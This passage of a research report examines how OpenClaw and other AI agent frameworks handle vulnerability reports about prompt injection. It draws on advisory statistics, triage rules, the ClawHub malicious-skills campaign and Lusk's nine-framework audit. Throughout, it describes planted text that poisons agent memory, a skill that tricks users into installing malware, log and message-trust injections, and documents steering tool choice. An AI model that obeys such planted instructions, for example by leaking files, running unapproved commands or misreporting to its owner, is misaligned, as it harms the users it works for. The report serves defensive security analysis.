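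The rule on memory files fits poorly with the policy's distrust of the model. One of the policy's examples of an out-of-scope report is an attacker writing malicious text into a memory file that the agent later retrieves, because the maintainers reason that the attacker must already have had an operator's access. But the agent also writes to its memory, and strangers can influence what it writes. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting the public to email an OpenClaw assistant and try to extract a secret. After about 500 emails, the assistant noted in its memory that the emails were probably part of a coordinated security exercise.

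That note was harmless and correct, but a more skilful message might lead an agent to store a false instruction in a file that the policy treats as trusted, even though the sender never had an operator's access. It is unclear how the maintainers would classify a report of such an attack. They could close it under the rule on memory files, but the reporter could reply that the untrusted model wrote the instruction.

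OpenClaw's current *Security trust model* now extends the arrangement from one operator to "a mutually trusting team". By default, any agent with tools that runs outside a sandbox can read and search the transcripts of every other agent on the gateway, including conversations with other people. Colleagues may be happy to trust one another with that access, but they have much less reason to trust every web page and email their colleagues' agents read. An attacker who plants text in one of those sources could reach the whole team's conversations.

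### What a report must contain

On 8 February the policy asked reporters for steps to reproduce the flaw, an assessment of its impact and, if possible, a small demonstration. Two weeks later it required eight items, including a demonstrated impact and advice on how to fix the flaw. The maintainers explained they were receiving many findings from AI-based scanners and wanted reports from people who understood the issues.

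They then added a checklist for the fastest handling. According to the latest text, reporters should:

- identify the exact file, function and lines
- show the attack working on the latest release or the current development code
- connect the harm to one of OpenClaw's documented trust boundaries
- state that the attack doesn't depend on hostile operators sharing a gateway
- explain why none of the exclusions applies

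The maintainers may close a report that falls short of this as invalid, or take no action on it.

OpenClaw requires reporters to propose a fix. According to its trust page, which the policy recommends for full reporting instructions, the maintainers hoped this would filter out automated reports and speed up their own work. The requirement has probably become a weaker filter since then, because AI tools can write plausible fixes as well as plausible reports.

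These requirements fit conventional bugs better than prompt injection, which often involves no faulty line of code. A reporter could point to where OpenClaw might have asked for confirmation, much as Rehberger suggested limits for OpenHands, but that would be requesting a new safeguard. The evidence rules would discourage many of these reports even without the exclusion.

OpenClaw offers no bounty. Its policy calls the project "a labor of love" with no budget for paid reports and asks people to contribute code instead. This wording remained after OpenAI's support became public. But the trust page promises to consider bounties for serious findings case by case.

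The trust page also says that "Nothing is out of scope". In context, this refers to the parts of the software that the security programme covers, such as the phone apps and the marketplace for add-ons. The policy excludes kinds of flaw, so the two statements can both be true despite seeming to conflict. But a reporter who reads the trust page first could easily spend days on a report that the policy rules out.

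The same page sets deadlines, which Cline, OpenHands and OpenCode don't. For a critical flaw, OpenClaw aims to reply within 24 hours and release a fix within 7 days. For a high-severity flaw, the targets are 48 hours and 30 days. The current documentation asks people not to publish until a flaw is fixed, and doesn't give a date after which they may publish anyway. That instruction makes little sense for a report the maintainers have declined, since no fix will follow.

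### How the maintainers close a report

OpenClaw's *Security Triage* describes how to decide what happens to a report. The document is written as instructions for an AI agent, which examines the report and drafts a reply for a maintainer to post. It allows a report to be closed only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- It duplicates an existing advisory or a flaw that the maintainers have already fixed.
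- It is wrong about how the released software behaves.
- The security policy puts it out of scope.
- The maintainers fixed the flaw before any affected version came out.

A fix in the development code isn't enough to close a report if the latest release is still vulnerable. This rule protects users better than closing the report once the fix is written. The agent can also recommend narrowing a report's claims instead of closing it, so a reporter who exaggerates the severity of a real bug doesn't lose the whole report.

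The agent first compares the report with the trust model and the exclusions, then checks the released software, and only then assesses whether the attack crosses a real boundary or is "just prompt injection". A report of prompt injection can therefore be ruled out of scope before anyone considers how much harm the attack would do.

In the last check, the agent must point out any intended functionality that a repair would remove. It should prefer repairs that preserve the way people use OpenClaw, unless the boundary requires something stricter. Maintainers at LangChain and Cline also seemed most willing to fix a flaw when they could keep the feature, but neither project had written this down as a rule, as OpenClaw has.

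Each reply that closes a report must give the exact reason and cite the code and the affected releases. Rehberger and Cybershadow received no reply, and would have learned much more from one like this.

### Three test reports

Three invented reports show what the narrowing changed.

| What planted text does | Flat exclusion, read literally | Narrowed exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the agent give its owner a false summary | Rejected | Rejected |
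| Makes the agent send a private file through a mail tool its owner allowed | Rejected | Rejected |
| Makes the agent run a command without the approval its owner required | Rejected | Accepted |

The false summary is the easiest case to classify, because the agent hasn't exceeded its permissions and the maintainers have no broken security boundary to fix.

Even if the owner had told the agent never to reveal private data, leaking the file would probably not count as bypassing a policy. OpenClaw treats instructions to the model as a way to reduce risk, and counts only limits enforced by code as security boundaries. The report would be valid if the owner had blocked the mail tool in OpenClaw's settings and the planted text got the agent to use it anyway.

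OpenClaw accepts more reports about approval checks than OpenCode, which treats a bypass of its permission prompts as out of scope. A real case from the spring resembles the invented one. OpenClaw had a guard to stop the agent from changing certain saved settings, but its list of forbidden changes was incomplete. The maintainers replaced it with a short list of permitted changes in version 2026.4.23. According to OSV, they kept the severity at high even though only the owner could use the affected feature, because the model is not a trusted principal and the guard was meant to restrain it. The sentence they had added to the policy in late winter thus helped the report qualify as a vulnerability.

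The latest policy excludes reports that the approval check did not account for everything an approved command would load. It also excludes reports that a warning system detects a disguised command in one part of OpenClaw but not in another, unless the command gets past a boundary. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the owner's computer without asking, which is intentional according to the documentation. A report that planted text ran a command on a default installation is therefore out of scope, because the approval check was off and nothing was bypassed.

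### The case for excluding prompt injection

The maintainers can't fix a model's tendency to follow planted text, and they don't choose the model. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a public contest in 2026 with 272,000 attacks on agents. The attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now superseded. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent performed the harmful action and hid it from the user, so looser criteria would have given higher rates.

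A report might therefore be reproducible with one user's model but not with another's, even though OpenClaw's code is the same. Even at a 0.5% success rate, 10,000 attempts would produce about 50 successes. If each counted as a vulnerability, the maintainers would have about 50 reports to process and nothing in their own code to fix. The CVE Program similarly declines to count every bypass of an inherently imperfect detection technique as a vulnerability.

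Irarrázaval's experiment supports the emphasis on models. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few lines of security instructions, never revealed the secret. No successes in 6,000 independent attempts would suggest a true success rate below about 1 in 2,000, but these attempts weren't independent, since one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. The assistant also had instructions not to reply to emails, and early in the test it began treating whole batches as suspicious after a few obvious attacks. Irarrázaval nevertheless became less worried about prompt injection, and suspected that weaker models would have done worse.

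OpenClaw's maintainers also need to attend to its own boundaries. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, which confirmed 24 flaws, 2 of them high severity and none critical. In some, a restriction was lost as a request passed through several steps, while in others OpenClaw checked one thing and then acted on another. The project fixed all the flaws that needed action. It can fix flaws like these for every user at once, whatever model they run.

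### The case against

Code can't fix prompt injection in general, but it can block some of the routes it takes. The maintainers fixed the folder-name flaw in code. They also remove special markers from outside text, because some self-hosted models would otherwise process part of a web page as a system message. MITRE (2026) describes a demonstration from 3 February in which researchers at HiddenLayer used a web page to abuse OpenClaw's own control markers. These fixes don't stop a page from influencing the model through its wording, but they remove specific advantages for attackers.

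The narrowed exclusion doesn't clearly allow for such reports. The folder name didn't bypass a login, sandbox or tool limit, so a maintainer could close the same report today as prompt injection alone. The policy would be better if it accepted any report that identifies a flaw in how OpenClaw handles outside text, even if the reporter can't show a bypass.

A more serious objection is that the maintainers choose the defaults. They argue that they can defend only the boundaries they control, but their own default settings leave the sandbox off and let the agent run commands without approval. Someone who keeps these settings has the least protection from planted text and is also the least able to make a valid report, because a boundary that is switched off can't be bypassed. Under the CVE Program's current rules, insecure defaults normally count as vulnerabilities, so a researcher who requested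 an identifier might still get one even though OpenClaw describes these defaults as intentional.

Users may not realise which settings they have. The trust page still states that OpenClaw denies unlisted commands by default and asks the user for approval, but the current documentation describes the opposite. Its roadmap also listed explicit approval for sensitive actions as a goal for protecting against prompt injection. OpenClaw offers such approvals, but the owner has to turn them on.

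The project has acknowledged the general danger. In January, when it was still called Clawdbot, its security documentation warned that no setup was "perfectly secure", and the current page on prompt injection says that restricting who can message the agent doesn't remove the risk. It recommends having a separate agent without tools read untrusted material and pass on a summary. Yet the current overview of OpenClaw's security tells people who keep the defaults that they are "in good shape". The defaults it describes mainly control who can reach the agent. They do little to protect an owner who asks it to research a topic on the web, the first scenario Palo Alto Networks examines.

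Critics of the exclusion also argue, a little too strongly, that nobody tracks the risk users bear. MITRE records some attacks on OpenClaw in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and OpenClaw publishes a threat model that covers prompt injection. But users can't tell from either whether the version they run is easier to exploit than the last one. They could learn that from an advisory, but OpenClaw doesn't publish one when it closes a report as prompt injection. Ten researchers could privately report the same dangerous combination of default settings without any user hearing of it.

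OpenClaw could reduce this problem without treating every successful injection as a vulnerability. Its policy already allows the maintainers to handle some excluded findings as "hardening", or extra protection that doesn't repair a recognised flaw. They could publish a short list of the injection reports they close, giving the settings involved and the change that would have prevented the harm in each case. The exclusion would then be fairly easy to defend where an owner deliberately gave the agent a dangerous permission, though harder where the permission came with the installation.

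## OpenClaw: 470 advisories in eleven weeks

OpenClaw's policy describes which reports the maintainers will accept, and its published advisories show what they accepted in practice. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) covers 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026. Shifat and colleagues had found only 295 advisories across 133 packages in thirteen months.

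The advisories came in three waves. The first 73 appeared by 16 February and came from what the study calls a coordinated audit. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first wave. The remaining 247 appeared between 1 March and 15 April. At the peak, about 12 advisories appeared each day. Some came from companies with AI scanners. The title of Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* suggests that these companies were openly competing for credit by mid-February.

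The total doesn't show that OpenClaw handled reports badly. OpenClaw attracted far more scrutiny than most projects, and one mistake repeated in several places could produce several advisories. Counts also depend on whether a project publishes advisories, and All Hands AI published none for Rehberger's image leak.

### Where the flaws were

Suwansathit and colleagues assigned each advisory to the part of OpenClaw that contained the flaw. They give figures for both the full set and an earlier count in February.

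| Component | What it does | February | April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects messaging accounts to the agent and its tools | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | Receive messages from services such as Slack and Telegram | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Decides which operating system commands may run | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Carries out the model's requests to use tools | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
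| Sandbox | Separates the agent's work from the rest of the computer | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Installs and loads add-ons | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text the model reads | Combines instructions, past conversation and outside material | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Three other components | Connect OpenClaw to the host computer, the model's provider and other agents | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |
| Total | | 190 | 470 | 100% |

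The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 advisories rated critical and 47 rated high. An attacker who controls it can reach everything it connects.

Parts of the paper's analysis still use the February count of 190 advisories. The detailed discussion covers 35 advisories about messaging channels and 40 about the gateway, although the overview gives 119 and 121. The explanations of what went wrong are therefore based mainly on the first 190 advisories, and the other 280 may have different causes. The paper also describes the February count as the initial audit, but the first wave had only 73 advisories, so the researchers probably took the count partway through the second.

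### What the 2.3% means

Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the text the model reads, which seems very low for an agent whose best-known weakness is prompt injection. OpenClaw may have had few flaws of this kind, the maintainers may have closed most such reports under their policy, or the study may have counted many of these flaws under other components.

The idea that such flaws are rare is partly true. An agent that summarises email has to read email, so most outside text reaches the model by design. OpenClaw's code is at fault only if it lets text in by an unintended route or gives the text more authority than it should have, and there may be few places where that can happen. Planted text could still succeed often, even if the code has few bugs of this type.

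The effect of the policy is harder to judge because the maintainers don't publish the reports they close. *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* counts 1,309 reports received through GitHub between 10 January and 30 April. The maintainers had published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. If one in twenty of the closed reports concerned prompt injection, that would be about 37, more than three times the 11 in the study. Steinberger's examples of invalid reports include "plugins execute code" and complaints that the agent runs commands, but none is clearly about prompt injection. The true number could be much higher than 37 or close to zero.

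The text the model reads accounted for 5 of the first 190 advisories (2.6%) and 6 of the next 280 (2.1%), so its share did not rise after the maintainers narrowed the exclusion. But this is weak evidence about the policy's effect. The narrowed policy allows reports of injections that get past a login or sandbox, and the study would probably have counted those under the gateway or the sandbox.

The evidence is strongest for the third explanation. Each advisory counts towards only one component, whereas Shifat's annotators could give an advisory several labels and found prompt injection in 18 of 100. Suwansathit and colleagues discuss a flaw under messaging channels in which OpenClaw passed Slack content to the agent without cleaning it. Snyk describes another flaw that let a model influenced by planted text change protected gateway settings, but labels it as insufficiently detailed access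 control.

A second study, *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), sorts OpenClaw's flaws in a similar way. It has a category for prompt handling, but it puts the copying of untrusted text into a log under network and communication, because developers would fix it where the program writes the log. That choice suits a study of code repairs, but the 2.3% doesn't measure how often planted text can trigger a flaw.

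### How an injection concern became an accepted flaw

The maintainers accepted the report of the log flaw even though their policy seemed to rule it out. According to GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026), OpenClaw copied certain details of failed connections into its logs without cleaning them or limiting their length. Anyone who could reach the gateway could add text to the logs without signing in. If the owner later asked an AI to help read the logs, that text might influence the AI.

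The maintainers fixed this in version 2026.2.13 and published the advisory on 17 February, while the policy still excluded all prompt injection attacks. They could have closed the report because the harm depended on someone later giving the log to a model, but careless logging is a recognised mistake with its own CWE entry, and fixing it took nothing away from users. The advisory is labelled as a logging error and mentions indirect prompt injection as the consequence. Its severity is 3.1 out of 10, which seems reasonable for an attack that needs so much help from the owner.

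GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) describes a more serious flaw, with a severity of 7.8. OpenClaw marks some messages to the model as trusted system messages. Output from background tasks should have had less authority, but it could reach the model as a trusted message and influence what the agent did later. OpenClaw already had a way to lower the trust level of output from finished commands, but one code path didn't apply it. The advisory, dated 9 April, labels the flaw a trust boundary violation. Version 2026.4.8 fixes it.

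The maintainers accepted this as a flaw under the narrowed policy because the software had broken their own rule separating more trusted text from less trusted text, even though the background output did not have to get past a login or a sandbox. A report like the one about the folder name might therefore have a better chance of being accepted today than the policy's wording suggests, if the reporter can show that OpenClaw trusted outside text more than it was supposed to.

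In an earlier, similar case, an OpenClaw agent that received a message from another agent stored it as though its user had typed it. An attacker who influenced the sending agent could then give instructions to the receiving one. To fix this, the maintainers began recording each message's source and adding a note for the model when the sender was another agent. They also stopped OpenClaw from saving these messages in the agent's memory as if they came from the user.

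The fix corrects false information that OpenClaw was giving the model. It doesn't guarantee that planted text will fail, because the model can still ignore such a note.

### The same check in many places

Suwansathit and colleagues' main finding is that OpenClaw had no common way to decide whom or what to trust. Each component, and often each entry point within a component, made its own checks. Messages between agents and background output reached the model by different routes, so the February repair for messages did not prevent a similar mistake with background output, which the maintainers fixed in April.

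The clearest example is how OpenClaw checked who was sending it instructions. An owner can list the people who may instruct the agent through a messaging service. Most services give every account a permanent identifier, along with a display name or username that the user can change. Several of OpenClaw's adapters, the code that connects it to each service, accepted the changeable name as proof of identity. A stranger who took the name of someone on the list could then instruct the agent directly, without prompt injection.

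The researchers found this error in 13 of the 35 channel advisories they examined closely, including ones for Telegram, Discord, Google Chat and Matrix. The fix for the Nextcloud Talk adapter deleted the code that compared names, so that only the permanent identifier counted. The Telegram fix was similar, but updating would have locked out people whom owners had listed by username. The maintainers therefore added a repair tool that looks up each listed username and replaces it with the account's number. However, the tool can only find the account that has the username now, which may not belong to the person the owner originally chose.

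The Telegram adapter had an automated test that checked that matching by username worked. The maintainers kept the test but reversed the expected result, so it now checks that OpenClaw refuses a message matched by username. The developers had evidently meant username matching as a convenience and had not considered who else could use it.

Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared identity check would have prevented all 13 flaws. That is slightly too optimistic, because each adapter would still have to pass the shared check the right information from its own service. A mistake in the shared code would also have affected every service, but the maintainers could have fixed it in one place. Anyone writing a new adapter would also have had to consider which identifier was permanent.

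Separate checks can also make severity scores misleading. The study describes three gateway-related flaws, none rated critical, that together could have let an attacker who influenced one of the agent's tool calls run commands on the owner's computer. A maintainer assessing any one of the three reports alone could reasonably have thought it less urgent than the combination. The maintainers fixed all three flaws. OpenClaw now restricts which gateway addresses the agent's tools can contact, and the route for remote commands can no longer change the rules for approving commands.

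The command policy had a different problem. OpenClaw judged a command by its text, but the operating system could interpret the same text differently. The maintainers patched three flaws of this kind between 22 and 24 February. Two patches made OpenClaw reject commands it could not analyse reliably, and the third added code to work out which program a command would actually start. The researchers doubt that longer lists of forbidden commands would solve the problem.

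Zhang and colleagues provide some independent evidence that the same mistakes kept recurring. They used 229 advisories from before April to write rules for two widely used code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, then tested the rules on 217 later advisories. With only general-purpose rules, Semgrep detected 21.7% of the later flaws and CodeQL detected 13.8%. Adding the new rules raised those rates to 66.8% and 75.1%, nearly the same as for the older flaws.

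The researchers measured these detection rates leniently, counting any warning in a file that the maintainers had changed to fix the flaw, even if the warning was about something else. The rules also produced many false alarms. Only 6 of the 50 warnings that the researchers checked from OpenClaw's June code were correct. Maintainers could use such rules to look for repeats of a known mistake, but they would have to discard about seven false warnings for every real one.

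OpenClaw moved more of its features into plugins during the spring, which Steinberger said made the trust boundary clearer. Inconsistent checks remained a problem, however. In an audit that ClawBeat summarised in September, Trail of Bits found that OpenClaw sometimes used several internal names for the same thing and treated them inconsistently. It also recommended rechecking permissions during long-running tasks, so that an owner can stop a task already under way by withdrawing access.

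On 26 September, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed a missing authorisation check in the Slack adapter, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100582* (2026) listed the same type of flaw in the Microsoft Teams adapter. These may be two separate mistakes, or one mistake recorded once for each adapter. Either way, flaws in individual adapters were still appearing more than seven months after the first wave.

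### Skills and the report in issue 5675

Owners can extend OpenClaw with skills, small packages of written instructions that may also include programs. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, said in February that most people find them on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. OpenClaw adds a skill's instructions to the text the model reads and, according to Suwansathit and colleagues, treats them as if they came from the owner. A malicious skill can therefore have much the same effect as prompt injection, except that the owner has installed the malicious instructions.

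In February, someone used public issue 5675 in OpenClaw's repository to report a skill advertised as providing financial data. The skill had no such function. Its instructions required users to first install a helper program, which was malware for Windows or macOS. The agent would pass this on as ordinary setup advice, and the user would install the program without involving OpenClaw's command policy. Suwansathit and colleagues name the account that published the skill but not the person who reported it, and they don't describe how ClawHub responded.

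On 1 February Koi Security reported that it had examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. According to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*, Koi linked 335 of them to a single campaign.

OpenClaw announced a response on 7 February, a date given in Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*. Every skill published on ClawHub would now go through VirusTotal, which compares it with known malware and uses a language model to assess what it does. In its announcement, OpenClaw described three possible results:

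- ClawHub automatically approves skills that appear harmless.
- It adds a warning to suspicious skills but leaves them available.
- It blocks downloads of skills that VirusTotal identifies as malicious.

ClawHub also rescans active skills every day in case a harmless one becomes malicious. Blocking a skill prevents new downloads but doesn't by itself remove copies people have already installed.

The malware in issue 5675 was stored outside the skill, so checking the skill's files against known malware might have found nothing. The language model was more likely to detect the problem, because VirusTotal had designed it to look for instructions to download and run outside programs. OpenClaw warned that a skill could still use ordinary language to direct the agent to do harm without matching any known malware, and that a carefully written prompt injection might go undetected.

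The scanner also flagged many harmless skills. In about a month to the end of April, the ClawHub team closed more than 700 moderation issues, around 460 of which were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious. These appeals took up time the team could have spent on reports of real malware. Users may also learn to ignore a warning they often see on harmless skills.

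Scanning did not keep out every malicious skill. On 25 June, more than four months after scanning began, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported several new ones, including two that stole information from Mac users. Without figures for how many skills people had uploaded by then, we can't tell whether ClawHub had become safer since February.

OpenClaw has since added more checks. According to the project's blog index, it worked with NVIDIA to scan skills for hidden instructions, addressing a gap it had acknowledged in February. It also gave each skill on ClawHub a card explaining what the skill does and where it came from. The posts are undated, but their order suggests that both changes came between May and September. After the September audit, the Chinese technology company Tencent added its own scanner to the review of every uploaded skill and plugin.

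Suwansathit and colleagues recommend reviewing skills before publication, signing them cryptographically, and telling the model which instructions came from outsiders. A signature can confirm that nobody has altered a skill since its author published it, but that would not have helped with issue 5675, where the published version was malicious. Review before publication addresses that danger more directly, although it depends on reviewers or scanners recognising the deception.

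Very little of this activity appears in the advisory count. The 28 advisories about plugins and skills mostly concern OpenClaw's own software, such as a critical flaw in how it installed plugins. ClawHub handles malicious skills through moderation rather than advisories. In a single audit, Koi found more than ten times as many malicious skills as there are advisories in this category.

### Counts, fixes and repair times by late 2026

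Published totals for OpenClaw vary because researchers count different things. Zhang and colleagues collected 602 advisories that OpenClaw had published by 15 May. RadicalNotion's *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities*, which gathers records from other databases, listed 401 CVEs around June.

| Date in 2026 | What was counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Advisories in the component study | 470 | Suwansathit and colleagues |
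| 30 April | Advisories published by the project | 535 | OpenClaw |
| 15 May | Advisories published by the project | 602 | Zhang and colleagues |
| About June | CVE records | 401 | RadicalNotion |
| 23 September | Advisories reviewed by GitHub | 629 | Segal and colleagues |

Between mid-April and mid-May the project published a little over four advisories a day, down from about 12 in late February. At four a day, it would have had well over 1,000 by late September. GitHub's long review delays explain part of the difference between that figure and 629, but probably not all of it, so publication seems to have slowed considerably over the summer. Steinberger had already said in the spring that fewer reports were arriving, and credited the repairs. Some researchers may also have moved on to other projects.

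No reliable figure exists for the share of flaws that OpenClaw has fixed. Zhang and colleagues found the code change that fixed the flaw for 472 of the 602 advisories, or 78%. The real share is probably higher, because the database they used may lack links to some of the fixes. But the 78% covers only reports that the maintainers accepted. By 30 April they had published 41% of the reports they had received and closed 57%, including 95 of the 109 that GitHub listed as critical.

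Public issues show a similar pattern. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examined 358 issues with a security label in OpenClaw's repository and kept the 180 that described a specific concern. Maintainers or reporters had closed 137 of these (76%). As at LangChain and Cline, some closed issues may not have been fixed.

Repair times are even less certain, because the advisories generally omit the date the maintainers received the report. One early flaw let a hostile web page take over the gateway. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, researchers at DepthFirst found it, OpenClaw released a fix in version 2026.1.29 in late January, and the details became public on 3 February. The advisory for the log flaw came about four days after the fixed version, and the one for the background output flaw came a day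 after. In all three cases users could update before or soon after the flaw became widely known, but the dates don't show how long the reporters had waited for a fix.

The audit gives an upper limit on repair times. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced the programme behind the audit on 22 June, and by 21 September OpenClaw had released fixes for all the findings that needed action. If Trail of Bits began its work on OpenClaw after the announcement, no repair took more than about three months. That limit is too imprecise to show whether OpenClaw met the deadlines on its trust page.

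Many owners may not have installed the fixes. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify autonomous agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet and puts the number that attackers could directly take over through known flaws at more than 15,000. Frequent releases make it harder for owners to keep up, and GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* counted more than 80,000 code changes by late August. OpenClaw has since introduced a long-term version that changes less often. The maintainers put the audit fixes into both that version and the newest one, so owners can get them without installing every new feature.

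## Nine frameworks, one reporter

The projects covered so far mostly received reports from different people, so a quick fix could be due to a better report or a better-run project. Christopher Lusk's *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks* allows a somewhat fairer comparison, because he audited all nine with the same method. For each security check in a project's code, Lusk looked at whether the same check existed at every entry point that handled the same data.

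Lusk reproduced each finding at least three times, prepared a demonstration the maintainers could run, and reported the findings privately, one at a time. The work took about a month. Lusk came from vulnerability management and was fairly new to security research, so fame probably didn't influence how the maintainers responded.

The post is dated April 2025, which can't be right because it discusses OpenClaw, a name the project didn't have until January 2026. Lusk probably meant April 2026. In that case, the reports reached OpenClaw during its third wave of advisories, when its maintainers were already dealing with several a day.

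### What happened to the 18 reports

Lusk filed 18 advisories. The outcomes in the post add up to only 15.

| Outcome | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Accepted and patched | 6 |
| Closed as by design or disputed | 2 |
| Still under a disclosure timeline | 7 |
| No outcome given | 3 |
| Total | 18 |

Of the eight reports with a known decision, six (75%) led to a fix. If the maintainers also decided the three missing reports, the share would be between 55% and 82%. Even 55% is well above the 13% of submissions that LangChain's Intigriti programme had accepted by December 2026 and the 41% of reports that OpenClaw had published as advisories by the end of April. Those two figures cover all reporters, including those who sent unchecked output from AI scanners. Lusk reproduces each finding, which probably explains much of the difference.

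The seven pending reports are harder to interpret, because some maintainers may have been working on a fix and others may not have replied at all. Mindgard's reports to Cline would have counted as pending for the 63 days they went without a substantive answer. Lusk doesn't say how long each report had been pending.

### Limits that exist only on the screen

Lusk kept finding the same kind of mistake in different frameworks. Many of them let people design an agent in a visual editor, which offers only certain steps and rejects certain connections. The engine that runs the design doesn't always enforce the same limits, so someone who sends a design straight to the engine can include steps or connections that the editor doesn't allow.

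Web developers ran into this problem some twenty years ago, when they found that a check in the visitor's browser is useless if the server doesn't repeat it. Lusk argues that agents add a difficulty, because the model can also produce input that the editor would have refused. An attacker could use planted text to get the model to do this without having access to the engine.

When the editor has a check that the engine lacks, the framework's code has a definite fault, so maintainers can't easily close the report as prompt injection alone. The most common flaw in the audit let an agent's environment reach a company's internal systems. The next most common was a list of forbidden actions that covered some routes to stored credentials but missed others. These are familiar weaknesses, as in the advisories that Shifat and colleagues studied, even where a model provides a new way to reach them.

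### A fix within hours and a refusal

OpenClaw's maintainers accepted and patched three of Lusk's findings within hours, so OpenClaw accounts for at least half of the six fixes. The targets on its trust page allow seven days to release a fix for even a critical flaw. A patch can precede its release, though, and Lusk doesn't say when users could install the fixed versions.

Two of the OpenClaw findings were unusually easy for the maintainers to accept. Lusk had read the project's recent security fixes, noted the kind of mistake each one corrected, and searched for the same mistake elsewhere. The maintainers had already decided these mistakes were flaws, so they had little left to debate. The recurring mistakes also fit the inconsistent checks that Suwansathit and colleagues found in OpenClaw.

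The maintainers of LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, gave the opposite answer and closed Lusk's finding as by design. Lusk disagreed at first but came to understand their reasoning, and now considers such a refusal legitimate "when the behavior is documented". The post doesn't describe the finding or LangGraph's documentation, so readers can't judge whether this refusal met that condition. Lusk admits that some findings in the audit were documented behaviour.

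The different answers don't prove that OpenClaw is better at handling reports. Lusk reported different flaws to the two projects, and a toolkit like LangGraph can reasonably leave more decisions to developers than a finished agent can. Lusk also had several reports outstanding when the post appeared, which gave Lusk a reason to be polite about maintainers in public.

Still, the LangGraph case went better than most of the refusals described earlier. The maintainers made a decision and explained it, and the reporter could see their point. Rehberger had reached no such resolution with OpenHands when he published.

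### Two projects with no findings

Lusk found nothing to report in CrewAI, a framework for groups of agents that work together, or in IronClaw, NEAR AI's Rust version of OpenClaw's design. Publishing these results was useful because researchers usually write only about projects where they found something.

Lusk credits IronClaw's result partly to Rust, which makes programmers state more precisely what kind of data each part of a program accepts. That may have helped, but Rust doesn't force them to check a user's permissions at every entry point. IronClaw's developers were also building a second version of an existing design, so they could avoid mistakes that were already public. One comparison can't show how much each of these factors contributed.

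CrewAI's clean result looks weaker in light of *Multiple Vulnerabilities in CrewAI Allow Sandbox Escape and Remote Code Execution* (2026), a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team. The notice described four flaws on 2 April 2026, probably around the time of the audit. CrewAI was supposed to run model-written code inside an isolated container. If the container software was unavailable, CrewAI fell back to a weaker sandbox that an attacker could escape, and planted text was one way to start the attack. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports between researchers and software makers, changed CrewAI's status for this problem from "unknown" to "affected".

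Lusk's method could easily miss a flaw like that. Comparing entry points reveals a check present in one place and missing from another, but it may not reveal what happens when a protection stops working. The audit also covered nine frameworks in a month, little more than three days each, so "no findings" here means that one method found nothing in a short time.

Lusk proposed a way to make IronClaw's tool builder safer, but as a public feature request instead of a security report. That avoided any argument about whether the existing behaviour was a vulnerability. It's a sensible route for many concerns about prompt injection, because the reporter often wants an additional safeguard and can't point to a broken one.

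### The LlamaIndex test that Lusk never filed

LlamaIndex is an open-source library that lets language models search collections of documents. Separately from the audit, Lusk tested whether one planted document could influence which tool a LlamaIndex agent chose. The agent used a model running on a local computer and had several tools and a collection of documents, all harmless except the planted one.

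The result depended on how the agent received the documents. When a retrieval tool passed on the original text, explicit planted instructions led the agent to choose the wrong tool in 50% to 83% of cases. When a different tool summarised the text first, the planted document had no measurable effect. According to Lusk, LlamaIndex's documentation did not mention that the choice between these tools affects security.

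This was a small test, and Lusk doesn't give the number of trials or name the model. The summarising model also has to read the planted text, so different wording might survive the summary. But the difference is large enough to deserve developers' attention, and it modestly supports OpenClaw's advice to have a separate agent summarise untrusted material.

Lusk did not report the result to LlamaIndex because its security policy, as Lusk describes it, explicitly excludes prompt injection. Lusk thought the exclusion reasonable. This differs from a refusal because the maintainers had no report from Lusk to refuse. The case would therefore be missing from any count of LlamaIndex's reports, even one that included private reports.

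The exclusion may have been less clear than Lusk suggests. The security policy in a copy of LlamaIndex archived in March 2025 doesn't name prompt injection. Its exclusions closely match those in LangChain's 2024 policy, and it also adopts huntr's. Lusk may have relied on huntr's exclusions or on a newer version of the policy.

LlamaIndex had certainly paid for reports that involved prompt injection. huntr's *run-llama / llama_index* lists 26 paid reports worth $23,375, compared with nine worth $915 on LangChain's page. At least eight of the titles on LlamaIndex's page describe an attack through the prompt. Four of these reports earned money:

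| Date | Consequence in the title | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Running an attacker's code | $1,500 |
| May 2024 | Running an attacker's code | $1,500 |
| February 2025 | Database injection and access to files | $750 |
| February 2025 | Database injection that could lead to running code | $1,500 |

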